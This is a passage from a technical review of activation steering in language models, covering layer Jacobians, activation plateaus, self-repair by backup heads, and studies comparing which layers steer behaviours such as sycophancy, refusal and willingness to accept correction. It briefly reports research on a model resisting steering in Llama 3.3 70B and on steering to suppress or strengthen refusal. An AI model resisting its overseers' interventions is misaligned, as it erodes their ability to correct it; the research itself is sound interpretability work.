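Farid's experiment on Pythia includes the interaction between tokens, because it follows the residual stream of a whole 16-token text. The models are much smaller, with 6 and 12 layers, and the results are averages over only eight prompts. For each layer, Farid estimated the largest singular value and divided it by the growth of the stream, so that a layer that only enlarged everything would not count as sensitive.

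Training made the layers much more sensitive. The average logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the 6-layer model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the 12-layer one. In the smaller model, that means a typical layer went from stretching its most sensitive direction about twofold to about tenfold. The exponent for the whole stack rose much less, from 0.87 to about 1.1 and from 0.45 to 0.58. (These whole-stack figures include the growth of the stream.)

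Farid compares the two with the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{\log\sigma_{\max}(P_0)}{\sum_\ell \log\sigma_{\max}(J_\ell)}.$$

Suppose two layers each stretch one direction tenfold and leave the others unchanged. If both stretch the same direction, a change along it grows a hundredfold and $\kappa$ is 1. If the two directions are at right angles, no change grows more than tenfold and $\kappa$ is 0.5. During training, $\kappa$ fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. Farid concludes from this that consecutive layers become less aligned.

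However, $\kappa$ can fall without any change in alignment. Suppose the two layers' favoured directions are always at right angles, and each layer stretches the other's favoured direction by a factor of 1.8. If training raises each layer's stretch along its own favoured direction from 2 to 10, $\kappa$ drops from 0.92 to 0.63, even though neither direction has moved. Farid's result therefore need not contradict the growing alignment that Aubry and colleagues found. In OLMo, the overlap between the directions one layer writes to most and those the next layer responds to most even rose slightly during training, from chance to twice chance. In trained Llama, it was at chance.

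To choose a layer for steering, we need the product of the Jacobians from that layer to the output. We cannot just pick the most sensitive layer, because the sensitivities of single layers greatly overstate how much a small change grows over the stack.

### When the push is large

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly moved one token's starting vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and followed the resulting difference through the layers. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the original push, as the linear account predicts. The smallest pushes were lost to rounding error, and even the largest were tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how large a push can be before the linear account fails.

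Larger changes behave differently. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". They moved the last token's state after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps, and ran the rest of the model each time. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions. (Other researchers call them activation plateaus.)

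The pattern also appeared in 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books, and it became sharper with training and model size. In models with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the input. When Janiak and colleagues changed the state after layer 7 of a 28-layer Qwen model instead of layer 1, the jump was smoother but still clear. They saw similar results in several other model families, with Gemma a notable exception.

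*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) investigated the cause of the plateaus in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump, so the number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. Early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones. Holding the outputs of the feedforward networks constant removed the plateaus completely, but holding attention outputs constant made little difference. The Jacobians of the feedforward networks were largest at the jump, so a Jacobian computed at the original state would not predict it.

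A network whose state is a single number $x$ reproduces this. Each layer adds $(x-x^3)/2$ to the state, which starts at 1. At that point the layers change nothing and the Jacobian is zero, so under the linear approximation no push has any effect. A push of −0.5 does fade, as the state moves from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. But a push of −1.1 takes the state to −0.1, and eight layers later it is at −0.998. If only two layers remain after the same push, the state reaches only −0.22. A push across the boundary at 0 therefore switches the state completely only if enough layers remain.

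### Does the model correct the push or ignore it?

A model may barely react to small random pushes even if it doesn't correct them. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push typically has only about 4% of its length within any given set of seven directions, so if seven directions dominate the output, almost any random push will have little effect on it. Fernando and Guitchounts's earlier finding that Llama's path corrects itself is open to this objection, unless the pushes lay along directions that strongly affect the output.

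Janiak and colleagues moved the state towards another prompt's state, which makes the plateaus they found harder to explain this way. Moving far enough in that direction changes the output completely, so the model does respond to it. If the model responded linearly, half of that change would appear at the halfway point. The flat stretch at the beginning therefore has to come from nonlinear layers that reduce the early part of the change.

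In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial states from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a state down into a few meaningful parts. These states did not have plateaus like those around real ones. This suggests that the stability is specific to regions where the model's own states normally lie, because plateaus that only reflected directions the network ignores should also appear around artificial states. This could be a problem for steering, since a steered state is partly artificial and may not have a plateau around it.

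The choice of random comparison also matters. Giglemiani and colleagues describe a dispute over the errors sparse autoencoders make when reconstructing a state. Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors changed the model's predictions more than random vectors of the same size did. Lee and Heimersheim then used more realistic comparisons, and the errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

The most careful test so far is by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They turned states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, and measured how far they had to turn before the state near the end of the model changed substantially. They then repeated this with mixtures of two such directions. If layers correct noise but preserve meaningful features, a mixture should need a larger push than either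 direction alone. They model the condition for leaving the plateau as

$$|a|^p + |b|^p = 1,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two parts of the push, each measured in units of the push that would be enough by itself. If $p=2$, only the total size counts and the mixture has no disadvantage. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$.

The median $p$ was 2.30 for concept directions. It was close to 2 for random directions, for differences between unrelated states and for the directions in which states vary most. For concept directions, $p$ was also above 2 in five other models, and it fell back to 2 as these directions were gradually turned towards random ones. The difference is consistent but small. At $p=2.3$, an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than at $p=2$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their concept directions match the model's true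 features imperfectly and that the real exponent is probably higher. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and misaligned directions lowered it.

They also acknowledge other explanations, such as that the layers might return any state to the region where real states lie, without treating individual features separately. So the flattening around natural states looks real, but it is still unclear whether it amounts to error correction for features.

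### Self-repair

Removing part of a model is another kind of large change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If replacing its output with the one it produces on an unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

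Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model compensated for their removal. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. Removing a useful head tends to shorten the residual stream, and the final normalisation divides by that length, so everything that remains is enlarged. This part of the repair needs no backup component and can happen even after the last layer.

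Other repair comes from specific attention heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where three attention heads help supply "Mary". The correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 points. Removing all three heads changed that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

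Gong and colleagues then ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the first three were gone. This identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.94. When they first removed other sets of three heads, chosen because they were at similar depths and removing them did similar damage, the AUROC was 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. General insensitivity therefore cannot explain the backups' response, which was specific to the loss of the original three heads.

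They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in an intact model, even when you measure its activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone. A Jacobian computed on the undisturbed model can therefore miss components that will later resist an intervention. It is less clear whether these components also resist steering, which adds something to the residual stream instead of removing a component. The resistance to steering reported in Llama 3.3 70B may be a related effect.

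### What this means for where to push

An early push passes through more layers, so the narrowing makes its final effect less specific. In the 32-layer example with one stretched direction, if a tenth of a push's length lies along that direction, that part ends up 34 times as large as the rest. Early steering vectors for two different behaviours could therefore change the output in much the same way. The steepest narrowing in Llama comes from the early layers, so pushing after the first five or so should avoid much of it.

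A change made at a late layer keeps its direction better, because late layers pass more of it on unchanged, but fewer layers remain to use it. A vector for "the user is a beginner" can change an explanation only if later layers compute what a beginner needs, whereas a vector that directly makes certain words more likely can work near the end. A late change may also have to be larger, because the residual stream often has a larger norm by then.

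The plateaus suggest that the useful range of strengths also depends on the layer. A push at an early layer should do little until it is strong enough to cross a boundary and then change the output abruptly, while a push at a late layer should act more gradually. A sweep that uses one strength at every layer, like the first round of Raj's, could therefore miss an early layer where a stronger push would have worked. Testing several strengths at an early, a middle and a late layer would show whether this happens.

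All this favours the middle of the stack for behaviours that need further processing, but it doesn't identify a single best layer. For a steering vector $v$, the product $P_\ell v$ gives a separate prediction for each layer, as long as the push is too small to cross a boundary or trigger a repair. Steering vectors that visibly change a model's behaviour may well be too large for these predictions to hold.

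## Where do layer sweeps find that steering works best?

The best evidence on where to apply pushes large enough to change a model's behaviour comes from trying them at different layers. In a steering sweep, researchers add each layer's steering vector at that layer, at several strengths, and score the model's behaviour. They build the vectors from one set of examples, choose the best layer and strength on a second, and check that choice on a third.

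Raj tested seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and the score was the average probability of that answer. The second round of the sweep used steering strengths from −2 to 2 and selected the layer whose largest increase and largest decrease in the score had the highest total. A layer that could raise the probability by 0.20 and lower it by 0.15 would therefore rank above one that could raise it by 0.30 but not lower it.

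Strong steering can also ruin the text, and a score that measures only behaviour may not reflect this. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steered Gemma 2 9B to be more willing to accept changes to itself. At too high a strength, the model repeated one question over and over, yet the language model judging the answers still scored this output +3 on a scale from −5 to 5. Hundia and colleagues therefore kept only settings where more than 28 of 32 answers were fluent. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, instead average a behaviour score and a coherence score, each out of 100, so gibberish that expresses the behaviour perfectly gets only 50.

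Raj chose layers by their effect on behaviour alone and considered capability only afterwards, when setting the strength. The strength was limited so that accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points on any of three benchmarks. On new questions, 40 of the 55 chosen settings stayed within this limit and kept their effect. Accuracy on school maths, which was not one of the three benchmarks, still fell by about ten points on average. Raj's best layers are therefore the best for changing behaviour, but other layers might produce the same effect with less loss of capability.

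### Scaling the strength

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so the same vector is a smaller push at a later layer. Suppose the stream has length 20 at layer 5 and 200 at layer 25. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to it turns the stream by about 27 degrees at layer 5 but only 3 degrees at layer 25. Attention and the feedforward network read a normalised copy of the stream, so they respond to the turn and not to the vector's absolute length. A sweep with one fixed vector length would favour the early layer even if the model were equally sensitive at both. Raj therefore reports the relative strength

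$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m_\ell}{r_\ell},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the length of the steering vectors at layer $\ell$ and $r_\ell$ is the average length of the residual stream there.

However, Raj's sweep does not hold $\eta$ fixed across layers. A strength of 1 adds a vector about as long as the average difference between the two kinds of example at that layer. If the examples differ by 10% of the stream's length at one layer and 40% at a later one, the later layer gets a push four times as strong in relative terms. Steering could work better there because the examples differ more, even if the later layer responds no more strongly to a push of a given relative size.

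Choosing the best strength separately for each layer avoids most of this problem, provided the range is wide enough. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) made Gemma 2 9B refuse more requests by adding single directions from a sparse autoencoder. At layer 20 of 42, 97% of the directions raised the refusal rate by ten points at some strength up to 20, compared with 54% at layer 36. Khan and colleagues used the same strengths at both layers, so layer 36 may be less responsive or may just need stronger steering.

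### The best layers

In Raj's three 32-layer models, steering worked best a little before the middle layer, while in Qwen2.5 7B it worked best well past the middle. In three other models, Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer for steering 20 concepts, including "evil" and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge.

| Model | Layers | Best layers | Relative depth | Behaviours with their best layer in this range | Sweep |
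|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.34–0.41 | 7 of 7 | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 | 7 of 7 | Raj |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.41–0.47 | 7 of 7 | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 | 7 of 7 | Raj |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 14–17 | 0.54–0.65 | 14 of 20 | Robertson and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 28–34 | 0.45–0.55 | 16 of 20 | Robertson and colleagues |
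| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 24–45 | 0.30–0.56 | 19 of 20 | Robertson and colleagues |

(Raj divides the layer's index by one less than the number of layers, which gives slightly larger depths: 0.35 to 0.52 for the 32-layer models and 0.63 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5.)

In Raj's sweep, the best layer depends more on the model than on the behaviour. Layer 13 in the 32-layer models and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 worked best in 20 of the 28 combinations of model and behaviour. Someone who has already swept a few behaviours in a model could reasonably start the next one at the layer that worked best for those.

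The best relative depth for steering a concept differs between models. For hedging, it was 0.53 in Gemma 3 27B, 0.55 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.96 in Gemma 2 2B. For making up facts, it was 0.68, 0.36 and 0.58 in the same three models. Hundia and colleagues swept layers 10 to 31 of Qwen3.5-9B and found that multiple-choice steering worked best at layers 11 to 18, so a late band is not typical of the Qwen family either.

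Only one concept falls outside the range for Llama 3.3 70B: a professional tone, which scored best at layer 5. In Gemma 2 2B, it scored best at layer 2. These models probably sound professional already, so almost any steering weak enough that it barely changes their output would score well. I would not draw conclusions about depth from these two results.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report best layers for four tasks in three of Raj's models. They tested only three layers for each combination, which the table gives in brackets:

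| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (7, 14, 21) | 16 (8, 16, 24) | 15 (8, 15, 21) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 14 (10, 14, 16) | 19 (19, 20, 21) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (10, 16, 22) | 20 (10, 12, 20) | 21 (8, 15, 21) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (10, 16, 20) | 10 (10, 16, 20) | 8 (8, 10, 12) |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that the best layer varies systematically by task. But in eight of the twelve cases the best layer is the first or last of the three tested, so the true optimum may lie outside the range. For sycophancy and refusal, the two tasks that Raj also studied, their best layers are two to six layers from Raj's. They also built their vectors differently from Raj and scored only the first token of the answer. The table is therefore weak evidence against a single band for each model.

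The sweeps partly test an idea from the theory of depth, that the second half of a model's layers does little for later tokens. If so, a vector meant to change the rest of the text should be added before the middle. Llama 3.3 70B fits this prediction, with 17 of its 20 best layers at or before layer 40, the middle of the model. Gemma 2 2B does not, with 19 of 20 after the middle. However, the prediction may not apply to these sweeps, because Robertson and colleagues add the vector again at every generated token, so it does not have to reach later tokens through attention.

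Fernando and Guitchounts's regimes don't narrow the choice of layer any better. Their middle regime in Llama 3.1 8B, layers 5 to 19, contains all of Raj's best layers for that model but is three times as wide as the band those layers cover.

### Where resistance to steering appears

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33, a relative depth of 0.41. In Robertson and colleagues' sweep of the same model, the 20 best layers have a median of 31, and none is later than 45. Layer 33 therefore seems to be at a depth where steering usually works well, which makes it less likely that the resistance was simply a failure of the steering.

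It is harder to tell whether steering at an earlier layer makes the model correct itself more often, because steering at layer 50 may also have less initial effect. A sweep would settle this if it measured how often the model corrects itself, with the steering strength at each layer set to give the same initial effect.

### How wide the bands are

The ranges in the first table show how much the best layer differs between behaviours, but not how much worse steering works at other layers. Robertson and colleagues found that some concepts had broad optima, where many nearby layers and strengths worked well, while others had narrow peaks.

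They link the difference to how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another. When the direction changes a lot, an average vector suits the concept poorly at any layer. For each concept, they measured this change by dividing the agreement between difference vectors from the same question by the agreement between all difference vectors. Concepts with higher ratios tended to need more trials to get within 5% of their best score ($r=0.44$) and to have lower best scores ($r=-0.46$).

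A separate experiment by Raj suggests a narrow band. Raj steered towards one behaviour and measured the change in the six others, at seven depths, with $\eta$ fixed at 0.2. The average change was 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 but no more than 0.016 at 0.33 and 0.50, which are about three layers away in a 32-layer model. These are side effects, so the band for the intended effect could be wider. They also peak at the depth where Raj's 32-layer models steer best, so steering at the most useful layer may also change other behaviours the most.

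Measurement noise makes bands look narrower than they are. Hundia and colleagues tested each multiple-choice behaviour on 50 questions. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost six points, so the sweep cannot reliably separate two layers whose true accuracies differ by four points. Some "best" layers probably scored highest by chance among several equally good ones.

The quality of the vector can matter more than the layer. On harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B, Azizi and colleagues found that the ordinary vector for refusal lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. When they removed the small part of the vector to which the model's output was most sensitive, the refusal rate rose to between 88% and 98% at the same layers. A sweep with the ordinary vector would have suggested that this model has no good layer for refusal.

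### Choosing the layer with the clearest separation

Several groups have tried to predict the best layer from the examples used to build the vectors, without steering at all. Hundia and colleagues use the discriminability index, $d'$. They project each example's state onto the steering vector and compare the two groups:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)}}.$$

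If the group averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. Computing it for every layer takes no extra runs of the model.

They compared the $d'$ index with full sweeps of 22 layers and five strengths for five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's gain. Testing the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best achieved 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. The index did worst on hallucination. In Gemma, its top layer raised the rate of made-up answers from 32% to 72%, while the best layer raised it to 96%. In Llama, steering at the index's top layer to increase sycophancy made the model less sycophantic than it was without steering.

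Hundia and colleagues did not compare choosing a layer by $d'$ with choosing a random or middle layer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a closely related measure, the share of the variance along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the groups. With groups of equal size and the same states, this share is $d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so it ranks layers in the same order as $d'$. Choosing the layer by this share gave an average score of 76.5% across five models, no better than the 76.6% for a random layer. The score without steering was 75.3%.

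The test conditions may explain the conflict. Hundia and colleagues excluded the first ten layers before using $d'$ to choose among the rest, and they picked the best of five strengths at each layer. Nguyen and colleagues used a single strength, so a good layer could rank below a worse one because its vector happened to be too short or too long.

### The most separable layer may not be the most steerable

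For open-ended answers, the usefulness of $d'$ depends on which token supplies the states. Hundia and colleagues built vectors in three ways:

| States used for the vector | Share of best gain, top layer | Share of best gain, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

Choosing layers by $d'$ failed most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B with vectors from the last token of the answer. For willingness to accept correction, hallucination and sycophancy, $d'$ was highest at layers 24 to 30, but steering worked best at layers 14 to 18. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering at the best layer raised sycophancy from 0.39 to 0.84, while the best of the three layers chosen by $d'$ raised it only to 0.52. Hallucination rose from 0.13 to 0.48 at the best layer, but only to 0.19 at the best of the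 three chosen by $d'$.

A likely reason is that $d'$ depends on what earlier layers have written, while steering depends on how later layers use it. By the last token, the model has finished a sycophantic or honest answer, and late layers can hold a clear record of which it was. That record may be of little use for producing such an answer. Bajwa and Poesio's finding that the best steering layer sometimes comes well before the best detection layer fits this explanation.

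A high $d'$ does not guarantee a good layer for steering either. The index reached 15 to 29 for vectors built from the last token before the answer and at most 6.9 for vectors averaged over the answer, yet the layer with the highest $d'$ was a more reliable choice for the averaged vectors. At best, $d'$ can rank layers for vectors built in the same way.

### Choosing the layer where the examples agree

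Robertson and colleagues use alignment, the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors at a layer, to narrow the search to the 15 most aligned layers. An optimiser that learns from earlier trials then searches these for the best layer and strength. They compute alignment from the last token before the answer, using 500 differences per concept, but steer with vectors averaged over the answer.

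Across their three models, this limit cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2 on average. The final score changed by 0.16 points out of 100. The limit noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, alignment for the Golden Gate Bridge concept peaked in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, which the limit excluded.

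Such failures were more likely when alignment before the answer and alignment over the answer rose and fell at different layers. Allowing the top 15 layers from both measures reduced the failures from eight to four.

The 15 most aligned layers included the best one in 75% of cases, compared with about a third for 15 random layers. But the 15 layers nearest the middle would have included 41 of the 60 best layers that Robertson and colleagues list, or 68%. This comparison is rough because they found some of those layers with other kinds of vector. Choosing the middle layers works worst in Llama 3.3 70B, where it would include 9 of the 20 best layers, so alignment may be most useful in deep models whose best layers are not near the middle.

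### Choosing the layer where the examples spread out

Nguyen and colleagues' own predictor treats the difference vectors as points and measures the total length of the shortest network of straight lines connecting them. They rescale each coordinate so that layers are comparable, then choose the layer where this network is longest. A second version first gives every difference vector the same length, so that only its direction counts.

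| Layer chosen by | Average score over five models |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| Separation | 76.5% |
| Random choice | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator, an earlier method that combines separation and alignment | 77.7% |
| Longest network | 78.0% |
| Longest network, directions only | 79.2% |

Most of the directions-only network's lead over LayerNavigator comes from Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, the network averages 81.1% and LayerNavigator 81.0%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods can choose entirely different layers. With three layers to choose for conscientiousness, LayerNavigator picked layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6%, while the directions-only network picked the last three, 33 to 35, and scored 84.9%. The ordinary version of the network, also with three layers, averaged 61.1% over six traits in this model, below the 64.3% of the unsteered model.

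Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score and separation can rank layers in opposite orders, since more variation between examples lengthens the network and makes the groups harder to tell apart. They do not prove that a longer network improves steering. The directions-only version also tends to conflict with alignment, because when all difference vectors have length 1, high alignment means the points lie close together and the network is short. One method therefore favours layers where the examples agree and the other layers where they differ, yet researchers have reported gains with both. I would not trust either as a general rule until someone compares them on the same models and examples.

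### Curvature and crowded features

Azizi and colleagues study how the model responds to changes in the steering vector. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a first token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the vector shows which directions are sharp, meaning small changes have large and erratic effects, and which are flat. Unlike the other predictors, this one uses the layers after the point where the vector is added.

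Azizi and colleagues suggest computing the matrix at a few layers and choosing the one where the flat part of the vector pushes the fewest validation examples the wrong way, which is a small sweep rather than a prediction. A purely static rule would choose the layer with the most even curvature, meaning the lowest ratio of largest to smallest curvature. In their reported results, the best of the three tested layers has the lowest ratio in 7 of 12 cases, counting one tie. Chance would give four, so this is a hint at most. The smallest curvature is also hard to estimate, and for one layer the ratio nearly doubled when they ran the estimation for longer.

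Khan and colleagues instead predict how strongly one must push a sparse autoencoder's feature at a given layer. Features whose directions have many close neighbours needed smaller pushes, perhaps because pushing one also moves the others. The rank correlation between this crowding and the push needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but it disappeared at layer 24 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B it was no stronger than −0.27. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a feature would work at all but not how hard to push it. Using crowding to choose which strengths to try could shorten a sweep, but it ranks features within a layer, so it can't be used to choose the layer.

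### What it costs to test the layers instead

Testing steering at candidate layers remains more reliable than predicting which layers will work. Nguyen and colleagues compared their predictor with W2S-Multi, which learns from test runs which layers suit each prompt. Over the same five models and six traits, with one to three layers, W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and the longest network 78.9%. The whole evaluation took 15.9 minutes with W2S-Multi instead of 8.4. That gain is worth a few extra minutes when the score is the probability of a single answer token. A static predictor saves more time on open-ended text, where testing each setting requires generating and judging full answers. The safest way to use it there is to let it propose several layers and then test them.

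## Can a model of depth predict the best steering layer without a sweep?

Most of the predictors in the last section score a layer using the states that earlier layers produced, but a steering vector takes effect through the layers after it. The product of those later layers' Jacobians gives a prediction of the effect of steering at each layer before anyone steers the model. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) made such predictions for three GPT-2 models and compared them with the measured effects of small pushes.

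### From Jacobians to a gain curve

Their method follows only the last token of a prompt. They run the model normally and record its states, then vary the last token's vector while holding the vectors of all other tokens fixed (the "frozen context"). Freezing the context loses no accuracy here, because earlier tokens cannot attend to the last one and so would not change when it is pushed. It would matter if the push went to several tokens.

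The push at layer $k$ is along a direction $v_k$ of length 1. This is the difference between the average last-token states for two classes of prompt, such as positive and negative reviews. The concept score is how far the last token's final state lies along $v_L$, the same direction at the end of the model. A push of size $\varepsilon$ at layer $k$ changes the score by about $\varepsilon g_k$, where

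$$g_k = v_L^\top J_{L-1}\cdots J_{k+1}J_k\,v_k.$$

GPT-2-large keeps 1,280 numbers per token, so each Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries. Nettasinghe and Joseph shrink it to a 32-by-32 matrix by tracking the push in only 32 directions at each layer. If the columns of $U_\ell$ are these directions, the reduced matrix is

$$\bar J_\ell = U_{\ell+1}^\top J_\ell\,U_\ell.$$

The first column is always $v_\ell$, so the predicted gain is simply the top-left entry of $\bar J_{L-1}\cdots\bar J_k$.

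The model includes the other 31 directions because a push can leave the concept direction and return to it in a later layer. Suppose one layer carries a concept push of 1 forward and also adds 1 along a second direction, and the next layer turns half of that addition back into the concept. The true gain is 1.5, but a model with only the concept direction predicts 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph chose the extra directions by following what concept pushes turn into over the next layers, averaged over 128 prompts. This worked better than choosing them at random.

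They used ten tasks, including film reviews, yes/no questions, toxic comments and ironic tweets. Each task had three separate sets of prompts: up to 400 per class to find the directions, 200 to compute the Jacobians and another 200 to measure the real gains. To measure the gains, they added and subtracted $0.1\,v_k$ at each layer of the full model and divided the difference between the two final scores by 0.2.

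| Model | Layers | Mean rank correlation | Mean linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation was at least 0.99 on every task. Some gain curves rose almost steadily to the last layers, while others had a broad peak or plateau in the middle and late layers.

### What the close match means

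The prediction and the measurement are two estimates of the same derivative. If the reduced model kept all 1,280 dimensions, the two would agree almost exactly for small pushes, except for differences between the two sets of prompts. The result therefore shows that 32 dimensions are enough in GPT-2-large, and that the average curve holds for new prompts from the same task. It does not yet show whether steering at a high-gain layer changes what the model writes.

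The pushes are also very small. If the residual stream has length 50, a push of 0.1 turns it by about a tenth of a degree. Nettasinghe and Joseph tried sizes from 0.01 to 0.5 and found good agreement over a broad range. But Raj's test of side effects used pushes a fifth as long as the stream, which may be enough to cross the boundary of a stable region.

A high rank correlation is also easy to get when a curve rises steadily, because ranking later layers higher would give a perfect score. The tasks with a plateau or a dip are a harder test, and the predictions for GPT-2-large matched those curves too.

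Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the improvement with size as a scaling principle, but most of it comes between the medium and large models, and the trend is less regular for individual tasks. The large model has only 774 million parameters. Other researchers have used Jacobians to steer much larger models, but the studies discussed below do not repeat this test of a whole gain curve.

An average curve can also hide differences between prompts. *Where to Steer* constructs an example in which the best of two layers depends on the input, and steering at the other layer makes the behaviour worse. Nettasinghe and Joseph compute a curve for each prompt before averaging, so their method could in principle choose a different layer for each prompt.

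### Spreading a push over several layers

The gains also determine how to divide a push between layers. If $u_k$ is the strength at layer $k$, the total change in the score is approximately $\sum_k g_k u_k$. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of a schedule as $\sum_k u_k^2$. For a target change $\Delta y$, the schedule with the least energy is

$$u_k = \frac{\Delta y}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,g_k,$$

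so each layer gets a push in proportion to its gain. Take three layers with gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 and a target of 0.1:

| Schedule | Strengths | Energy | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.044, 0.111, 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.244 |
| Equal | 0.091, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.025 | 0.273 |
| Best single layer | 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| Last layer | 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.250 |

To test the rule in the full GPT-2-large, Nettasinghe and Joseph kept the proportions fixed and searched for the smallest overall strength that reached each target. On every task, for targets from 0.05 to 0.2, their schedule used the least energy or tied for the least. Equal pushes often needed two to five times as much energy, and pushing only at the last layer often needed ten times as much.

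Part of this saving comes from defining energy as the sum of the squared strengths. Under that definition, spreading a push evenly over ten layers with equal gains takes a tenth of the energy needed to apply it at any one of them. If energy were the sum of the strengths without squaring, the best single layer would need the least energy, as the last column shows. The comparison with equal pushes is more informative, because both schedules use every layer. If all the gain were concentrated in between a half and a fifth of the layers, the saving would be two to five times.

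Low energy would be useful if it meant less damage to the text, but Nettasinghe and Joseph did not generate any text, so they did not test this. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, reports how multi-layer steering affects behaviour. Steering all layers instead of one raised the average score for following the target behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model. These were not minimum-energy schedules, so the result does not contradict the rule, but it shows that steering more layers can lower the score.

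### Why gains rise late while sweeps favour the middle

In Raj's sweeps, the best layers were at relative depths of 0.34 to 0.68, but many of the GPT-2 gain curves are highest near the end of the network. The results come from different models and tasks, and the two methods measure different things.

Nettasinghe and Joseph define the score in a way that favours late layers. Suppose no layer changes the push, while the concept direction turns by 2.5 degrees per layer over 36 layers. A push along $v_0$ is then at right angles to $v_{36}$ and has a gain of 0. The gain rises to 0.71 for a push halfway through the model and to almost 1 for a push just before the last layer, even though no layer amplifies or weakens the push.

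Directions from early layers may also carry little information. In six of the ten tasks, every prompt ends with the same words, such as "Overall, I feel", so before the first layer the last token's vector is the same for both classes, apart from its position in the text. The difference between the class averages there is unrelated to sentiment, but the method still scales it to length 1. A low gain at that point reflects a poor vector, and a better one might work at the same layer.

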